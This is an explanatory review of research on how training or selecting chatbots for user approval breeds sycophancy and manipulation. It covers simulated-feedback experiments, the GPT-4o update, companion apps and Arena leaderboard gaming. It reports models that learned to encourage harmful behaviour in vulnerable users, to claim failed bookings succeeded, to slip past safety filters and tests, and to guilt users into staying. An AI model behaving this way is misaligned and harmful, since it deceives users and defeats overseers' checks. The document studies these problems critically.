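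The paper's margins of error come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't account for chance differences in which 1,024 items the models wrote about. If we treat each text as an independent sample, Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is about four standard errors, well beyond what chance would explain. Llama's fall is about two, and none of the other changes in the table reaches two. But nine of the ten rates rose, so the overall increase is more believable than most of the individual figures.

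The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and location. Averaged over both models and both methods, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

El and Zou checked the simulation by showing real people pairs of sales pitches and asking which would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated audience's 55.9%. This is good evidence that the simulated buyers had realistic tastes, but poor evidence that deception wins customers, because misrepresentation in those pitches had risen by only a third of a percentage point. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss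 into a certain win, that would explain about 0.3 points of a 6-point gain, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from something else. If marketplaces are similar, the best models would lose very few customers under a ban on false claims.

Many of the falsehoods were also small. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, and one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. These look more like embellishment than a plan to deceive, though the models made them even when told to stay truthful. Real readers, unlike the simulated audience, can also check facts and punish a model that invents them, as El and Zou acknowledge.

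### Simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

A year earlier, Williams and colleagues had found much worse behaviour in a setting closer to a chatbot app. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only replies labelled good or bad, which suits thumbs-up data because users rarely rate two answers to the same question. The researchers collected ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

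| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user feels tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| Booking: the user wants a flight, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led to a pleasant first experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
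| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed it outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it would do so in a current model.

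The simulated users rated harmful replies highest, so the basic result follows partly from the setup. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic and that most people in therapy would not reward encouragement to take drugs. They therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. Those users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and sensible advice to everyone else, even when the backgrounds didn't explicitly say that the users were gullible.

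Nobody designed the model to treat those users differently, but training for the highest ratings favoured it, because treating everyone well would have lost the vulnerable users' approval and encouraging everyone would have lost the rest. The simulation made it easier to tell users apart by giving the model a description of each one, though a companion app that remembers past conversations could provide similar clues.

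The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, the model behaved almost as badly with vulnerable users. But it did better on public safety tests, probably because the tests were more like the safety data than like a conversation with a dependent user. The mixture could therefore have made a harmful model look safe.

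Filtering worked better, but not reliably. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed any that looked harmful before the next round of training. The researchers tried guiding the filter with a plain instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. None of these methods was best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad replies, but the model learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and began to discourage travel, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this because the question sounds considerate.

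Standard tests would have missed much of the problem too. Training usually had no effect on sycophancy and toxicity scores, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. A marketplace that screened submissions only with tests like these could let such a model in. Reading conversations revealed the behaviour when it was blatant, provided the conversations were with the kinds of users the model had trained on.

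The researchers also asked a model to write out its reasoning before each reply. When it encouraged harmful behaviour, it almost always wrote that this was for the user's own good. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, but a reviewer who trusted it would often conclude that bad advice was well meant.

The main limitation of the study by Williams and colleagues is that it had no real users, because deploying these models would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also expected training over longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much.

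### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tried a milder version with real people. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a "Love Reaction", and do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

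In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight on hearts (Love Reactions) raised their rate by 9.7% and the higher weight by 28%. If the usual rate is one heart per 1,000 replies, a 28% rise is only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. In offline tests, both versions that trained on hearts did worse on safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The paper's introduction overstates these results when it says that the model maintained helpfulness and safety.

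The models' tone became more "positive and bubbly". Too much training made them repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. This kind of feedback gaming depends on the metric. In a contest scored on conversation length, saying goodbye would lower a model's score.

Han and colleagues did not measure deception, so their test can't show whether training on hearts made the models less truthful. It does show that a company can train on real approval alongside other goals without getting Williams and colleagues' worst results. The reward model still gave lower scores to some justified refusals, and the researchers relied on the separate safety goal to correct this. Outside developers in a marketplace might not include such a goal, especially if it doesn't improve their leaderboard ranking.

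### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. The update had won its A/B tests, and OpenAI released it despite its own testers' doubts. According to OpenAI, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, which is that the training gave too much weight to conversations that users liked.

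Both explanations are plausible, but neither is supported by an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI would need to train the same model without the thumbs-up data and compare the two, and its account describes no such test. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that A/B tests can favour a sycophantic model than that user ratings made the model sycophantic.

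The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

But that version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. The company still chose the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

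Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. An agreeable chatbot can be involved in serious harm, but we can't tell from these cases how much of it sycophancy caused, since some of these people might have had a crisis anyway.

### Where sycophancy arises in training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable answers and models learn this from their preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then to favour the better of two answers in preference training. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3,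 also had a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Yang and colleagues used three tests. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often it sides with the user's stated view, so 50% is neutral. The advice test covers personal problems and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

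| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
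| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training. OLMo's largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came during the final round of training on checkable tasks, which Yang and colleagues treat as separate from preference training.

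The researchers also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. Within each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that differed between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and confirmed that strengthening it made replies more sycophantic. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the pattern. Average activation was similar for supervised fine-tuning and preference data, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning.

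This is good evidence that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy in these models, or even the main one. It is weaker evidence against human preferences as a cause, because other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. Those models had gone through preference training and could have passed on habits that began there. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers also activated the sycophancy pattern more strongly, on average, than the rejected ones. The models are small, and studying them doesn't test what happened at OpenAI, where training included feedback from a live product.

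*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defends a version of the usual explanation. It shows mathematically that optimising for a reward can amplify sycophancy but does not create it. Sycophancy increases only if the reward tends to favour sycophantic answers among those the model already produces. In the paper's experiments, rewards often did favour such answers, and sycophancy changed as the theory predicted. The theory is compatible with the mixed results in the table. A model that already agrees with nearly everyone cannot become much more sycophantic, which may be why preference training left SmolLM3's opinion score at 91.8%.

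If Yang and colleagues are right, models in a marketplace could already be sycophantic before users vote on them. Outside developers mainly use supervised fine-tuning, which trains models on examples and produced the largest increases in the advice test. Datasets with personas, which describe particular characters or people, tended to activate the sycophancy pattern more than others, and developers of companion models have an obvious use for such data. Submissions could therefore differ a good deal in sycophancy depending on each developer's choice of data, and a leaderboard could then favour the more sycophantic ones.

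### From training one model to choosing among many

Most of these experiments used feedback to change a model, while a marketplace ranks finished models. Shapira and colleagues provide a way to connect the two. They analyse best-of-$N$ sampling, which Chai uses to choose replies. Let $g$ be 1 if a candidate is sycophantic and 0 otherwise, and let $U$ be the share of possible candidates that score no higher than it does. Selection then changes the rate of sycophancy by

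$$N\cdot\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\,U^{N-1}\right).$$

Suppose 30% of candidates are sycophantic, and they outscore 64% of all candidates on average, while the others outscore 44%. The covariance between sycophancy and score percentile is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.64 − 0.44) = 0.042. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates adds twice that, 0.084, to the chance of picking a sycophantic one, raising it from 30% to 38.4%. If sycophantic candidates tended to score lower than the others, the same choice would reduce that chance.

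Shapira and colleagues wrote the formula for replies, but it also applies to models drawn independently from a pool. Suppose a fifth of the models in a contest are sycophantic, scores follow a bell curve, and sycophancy adds half a standard deviation to a model's score. The chance of being sycophantic is 20% for a model chosen at random, 34% for the winner of a ten-model contest, and 55% for the winner of a 1,000-model contest. A larger contest finds better models, but it also more strongly favours any trait that is common among the very highest-scoring models. The example is illustrative because no published figure shows how much sycophancy helps a model on a real marketplace.

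The most relevant real-world data come from Han and colleagues, who studied ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly to attract Love Reactions. They used the reward model to predict how each version would change the rate of these reactions, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live A/B tests. They suggested blocking any new version with a worse predicted score, which would be a form of selection among models, but warned against using the score alone because it mainly captures a positive tone. Their results suggest that a platform could make its chatbot more effusive just by choosing which version to release, without training any version on Love Reactions.

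OpenAI's choice of the GPT-4o update is a real case of selection going wrong, but it involved only a few final candidates, all from one company. Krueger and colleagues also found that selection favoured influence on users, but only in a simulation. These cases make it likely that selection can favour sycophancy or manipulation when some models already behave that way. They don't show how often this happens, or that selection would produce anything as targeted as the behaviour in the therapy experiment.

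Selection alone would have done little at first in that experiment, because the original model almost never encouraged harmful behaviour. But developers in a marketplace can train this behaviour into a model themselves. The ratings and conversations Chai gives them are similar to the data Williams and colleagues used. A developer could train on those ratings, submit the new model and repeat, with no intention of harming anyone. The platform would receive only the finished model and might not know that the developer had trained it on user approval.

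## Do users prefer what is bad for them?

Training on users' approval produces a harmful model only if users approve of harmful responses. Williams and colleagues simulated their users and decided in advance what those users would reward. Experiments with real people have had mixed results. People liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less when it helped them with puzzles and money, but clearly preferred one when they discussed their quarrels.

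### Advice on decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger or how to work out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned each decision to no chat, a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one told to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Participants then chose, usually with real money at stake.

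Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Yet chatting with it moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with each side moving about 0.1 towards the other. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which could be chance.

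Sycophancy therefore made people stick to their first view, but the ordinary chatbot probably raised points they had missed, and this had a larger effect. On questions with a correct answer, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales and said whether they wanted it again for a later decision. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, and the share who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance. These effects are tiny, and smaller than the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2, which raised usefulness ratings by 0.18 points and the share who wanted the chatbot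 again by more than 5 percentage points. In a contest on this kind of task, a developer would gain much more from a better model than from making the chatbot more or less sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had not clearly increased since 2024. If users reliably rewarded more sycophancy, one might expect competition to have increased it. This is a weak test for companion apps, though, because the messages concerned impersonal decisions and the researchers rated only each model's first reply.

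### Advice about quarrels

People seem to want something different when the subject is their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or critical chatbot.

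After these live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its replies were better, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", so people who dislike flattery may still be influenced by it if they don't notice it.

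These results are good evidence that the same replies can win approval and make people less conciliatory. They are weaker evidence that people seek out flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of them, which few people enjoy. They also can't show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments with imagined disputes avoid that problem, but people may care less about a quarrel they never had.

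In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option. They had 500 people talk briefly about personal matters with three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. This group tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

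The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those assigned the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than those assigned the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. The harm is small. Because the people in the trial were not the ones who made the choice, the results can't show whether sycophancy is worst for those who choose it.

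### Why the studies differ

Conlon and Schwardmann agree with Cheng and colleagues that sycophancy makes people hold on to what they already think. They disagree about whether people like it, partly because their studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot that already agreed a good deal agree more, while Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism. Both results make sense if people like agreement up to a point and then tire of it.

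In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a Llama model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". A more relationship-seeking version might express emotion, talk about itself and show an interest in the user. On their scale, −1 is the coldest version, 0 the unaltered model and +1 the most intense. Users found the version at 0.5 most engaging, and +1 put them off. The researchers placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, so a developer competing for approval could still gain by making a typical model warmer. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew may have passed a similar peak for flattery, beyond which users liked the model less.

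Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined 12,759 Chatbot Arena votes on prompts in which the user had made a claim. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. The answer that agreed more won 28.4% of the votes, and the answer that agreed less won 19.8%. In the rest, both answers agreed with the user equally.

The margin varied with the kind of claim:

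| User's claim | Margin in favour of the more agreeable answer |
|---|---|
| Factual and valid | +14.2 points |
| Factual and disputed | +7.8 points |
| Moral or interpersonal and disputed | +19.6 points |
| Moral or interpersonal and invalid | +23.4 points |

All these votes came from one platform, so differences between experiments can't explain the pattern. When a user made an invalid moral claim and the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won more than 61% of the time. The overall margin rose from 7.8 points for the least consequential claims to 16.3 for the most consequential, so higher stakes did not make voters more cautious.

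The margin for invalid moral claims was smaller in other groups of voters. It was 3.4 points among crowdworkers whom Anthropic had asked to pick the more helpful answer. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values in five countries, preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. A marketplace's voters are probably more like Arena's, because both are ordinary users judging replies to their own messages.

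Some of these votes may reflect how an answer is phrased rather than what it concludes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote replies to moral dilemmas to sound more open to the other person's view without changing the judgment. Readers' ratings rose by 1.5 points out of 7 for human-written replies, but by only 0.13 for AI replies, which were already more receptive. A developer whose model sounds brusque could therefore win votes by making it more receptive, without having it tell users they are right. Phrasing can't explain everything, because Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately and people still preferred the sycophantic judgment.

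Averages also hide differences between users. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT. Many users found its flattery irritating, and one wanted the chatbot to "just answer the damn question directly." But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and said it helped them. If such users are more common on companion apps, a contest on those apps will reward sycophancy more than a contest on a general assistant.

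### Saying goodbye to a companion

People can also keep using a chatbot without preferring what it does, as De Freitas and colleagues found when they studied goodbyes. In their audit of companion apps, GPT-4o played the user, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty for leaving. The rates for all six apps were these:

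| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

With 200 replies from each app, Chai's figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the gap between Chai and Character.AI is unlikely to be chance. But the audit did not distinguish between the models behind each app, so it can't show whether Chai's contest raised or lowered its rate. Flourish, a wellness app, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. That fits the idea that the business model leads to manipulation, though one app is weak evidence.

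Their experiments compared five manipulative replies with a neutral farewell. The ratings for quitting come from people who only read the exchange:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Likelihood of quitting, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
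| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking, but none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many users were just being polite, and some were annoyed. All of these messages count as engagement when it is measured by conversation length.

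By a rough calculation, the "one more thing" reply could make a contest entry's conversations 2% to 4% longer on average. In the chat logs that De Freitas and colleagues examined, users said an explicit goodbye in between 11.5% and 23% of conversations. If they all reacted like the people in the experiment, the reply would add about 3.4 messages to each of those conversations. That averages 0.4 to 0.8 extra messages across all conversations, which usually run to 20 messages. The effect might wear off, since each participant met the reply only once and a user who sees it every night may stop answering.

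### Wanting a chatbot and benefiting from it

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for milder signs of this in a trial with 2,028 British adults. They randomly assigned people to talk with warmer or colder versions of their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

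In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, partly because ratings of the cold versions had risen. But users came to want the warm versions more. When conversations ended, they felt an average of 6 points sadder than users of the cold versions, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

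People did not find the warm versions more helpful, and after four weeks their effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The effect on loneliness and social connection was also indistinguishable from zero. Attachment and appeal peaked at about the same moderate level of warmth, so the most appealing model in a contest would probably also be the one people became most attached to.

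Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, though much of that would have happened with any version. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones added about one such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. "Dependence" may be too strong a word for this. The main measure of wanting was sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers set the schedule, so the trial can't show whether people would have chosen to use the warm versions more.

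A trial of a real companion app found less cause for concern. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups, 183 people in total, showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships, and four weeks later the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

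Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered a final survey two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no detectable effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

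Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and information, not company. Some said that during the ban they asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. *Living with AI Companions* suggests a similar explanation for users of Character.AI, linking their lower well-being to less contact with other people. However, that study is a survey, and neither Kirk and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues recruited heavy users of companion apps, so there is least experimental evidence about the people most likely to be harmed.

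### Which metrics would reward harm

Whether a contest rewards harm depends on both the metric and what people use the chatbot for. These judgments are inferences from the experiments, none of which ran a contest:

| Use | One vote | Session length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical decisions | Little reward for extra sycophancy | Unknown | Little reward, probably |
| Advice about quarrels | Rewards sycophancy | Unknown | Probably rewards sycophancy |
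| Companionship | Overrates warmth that later loses its appeal | Rewards manipulative goodbyes | May reward attachment without benefit |

The evidence about votes is strongest because several experiments asked people to rate or choose between chatbots, much as a marketplace does. For companions, session length is the worse metric because a manipulative response to a user's goodbye can prolong the session but can't affect a vote collected earlier in the conversation. For other uses, nobody knows whether sycophancy lengthens sessions, since Conlon and Schwardmann limited the time for each chat and Cheng and colleagues fixed the number of turns. A sycophantic chatbot might even shorten a conversation about a quarrel by giving the user the desired answer at once.

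The retention column is the least certain. Cheng and colleagues only asked people whether they would return, while Chai has recorded actual returns without asking whether users were better off. If people keep wanting to use a chatbot after their enjoyment fades, some will still be active on day 30 despite liking it less than they did on day 1. A platform could check for this by asking those users to vote again. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions' lead in engagingness had shrunk by about 60% by the twentieth session.

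Comparisons between models are unlikely to detect the kind of loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. If people see less of their friends because a chatbot answers their questions well, the model that users rightly vote the most useful might also cause the most loneliness.

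## Does a high rank show a better model?

A leaderboard could put the wrong model first even if every voter could tell which model was better for them. Votes are noisy, developers can prepare for them, and the formula that turns votes into ranks has weaknesses. Researchers have studied these problems mainly on Arena, which publishes its scoring code and some of its votes. Their findings suggest that a wide gap in score reflects a real preference among voters, but that a lead of a few places near the top is very weak evidence of one.

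### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model but reports scores on the scale familiar from chess. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $R_i$ and $R_j$, the chance that a voter prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

For a 10-point lead, $10^{-10/400}\approx 0.944$, so the leader wins 1/1.944 of the votes, or about 51.4%.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only differences between scores affect those probabilities, so Arena fixed an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and scored the rest relative to it. The method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. It can also compare two models that have never faced each other, as long as matchups with other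 models connect them.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary, gives Arena's overall board for 16–22 November 2026. The last column below applies the formula to its scores:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51.0% |
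| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 | 52.0% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52.3% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 53.4% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 | 1482 ±5 | 34,708 | 56.4% |

The gap between the top two models was within the margin of error, as it had been a week earlier, when IT之家 reported it as 4 points. Only 5 points separated fifth place from tenth. Even the model in thirtieth place would win about 44 of every 100 votes against the leader.

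Ranks also depend on what people ask for. No OpenAI model made the overall top ten that week, but four made the top ten on Arena's board for front-end web development. Claude Fable 5.2, seventh overall, came first on that board. It led the tenth-placed model by 81 points, which means winning 61% of votes between the two. Perhaps the leading models all answer ordinary questions well enough that voters struggle to choose, while a badly made web page is easy to spot.

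### The best of 27 variants

In early April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, debuted in second place on Arena. This confused users, who thought it was worse than models ranked below it. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation from TechCrunch, that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the released model to its leaderboard. In a statement quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to win human approval.

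Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 anonymous variants on Arena in the month before the release, plus 16 on Arena's board for image questions. Google tested ten on the main board between January and March, and the researchers saw none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on Arena.

Private testing inflates the winner's score even if all the variants are equally good, because a company that releases the top scorer tends to release the luckiest variant. With 27 equally good variants, the winner's score would be about two standard errors too high on average, because the highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve averages about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean.

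For a model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of the win rate is $0.5/\sqrt{3{,}000}\approx 0.9$ percentage points, or about 6.3 points on Arena's scale. Adding two standard errors, roughly 13 points, to the score of the tenth-placed model on the November 2026 board would have lifted it to third.

The bias shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena adds 27,000 new votes to the 3,000 from testing, the 13-point bias falls to about 1.3 points. If the variants differ in quality, part of the top scorer's lead comes from being a better model.

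Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya Vision 8B, on the live board twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates on the company's internal measures. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena answered the paper point by point:

| What Singh and colleagues reported | Arena's reply |
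|---|---|
| A few large companies benefited from extensive private testing | Any company may test as many variants as Arena has capacity for, and Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI |
| Arena had not disclosed this policy | Its policy on unreleased models has been public since 1 March 2024 |
| In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points | The researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades |
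| Identical models received different scores | The margins of error overlap |
| Open-source models received about 9% of the data | That leaves out models with downloadable weights, such as Llama; with them, the share is 40.9% |
| Arena shows large companies' models more often | It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience |
| Training on Arena data raised a win rate by 112% | The test used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, not Arena's voters |

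Arena is right about the 100 points. The simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ. The paper is also inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena's estimate of 11 points is close to the result of the simple calculation. The argument over open models is mostly about definitions, since the paper's figures for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%.

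The overlapping margins don't answer the complaint about identical models, because the researchers knew that the copies were the same. They argued that a company can gain several places by entering the same model twice and keeping the luckier score. Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still submit dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score.

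Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release. If Arena pools those votes with 3,000 from testing, about 8 of the 13 points would remain when Arena removed the label. LMArena also promises a public list of retired models in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in 2025.

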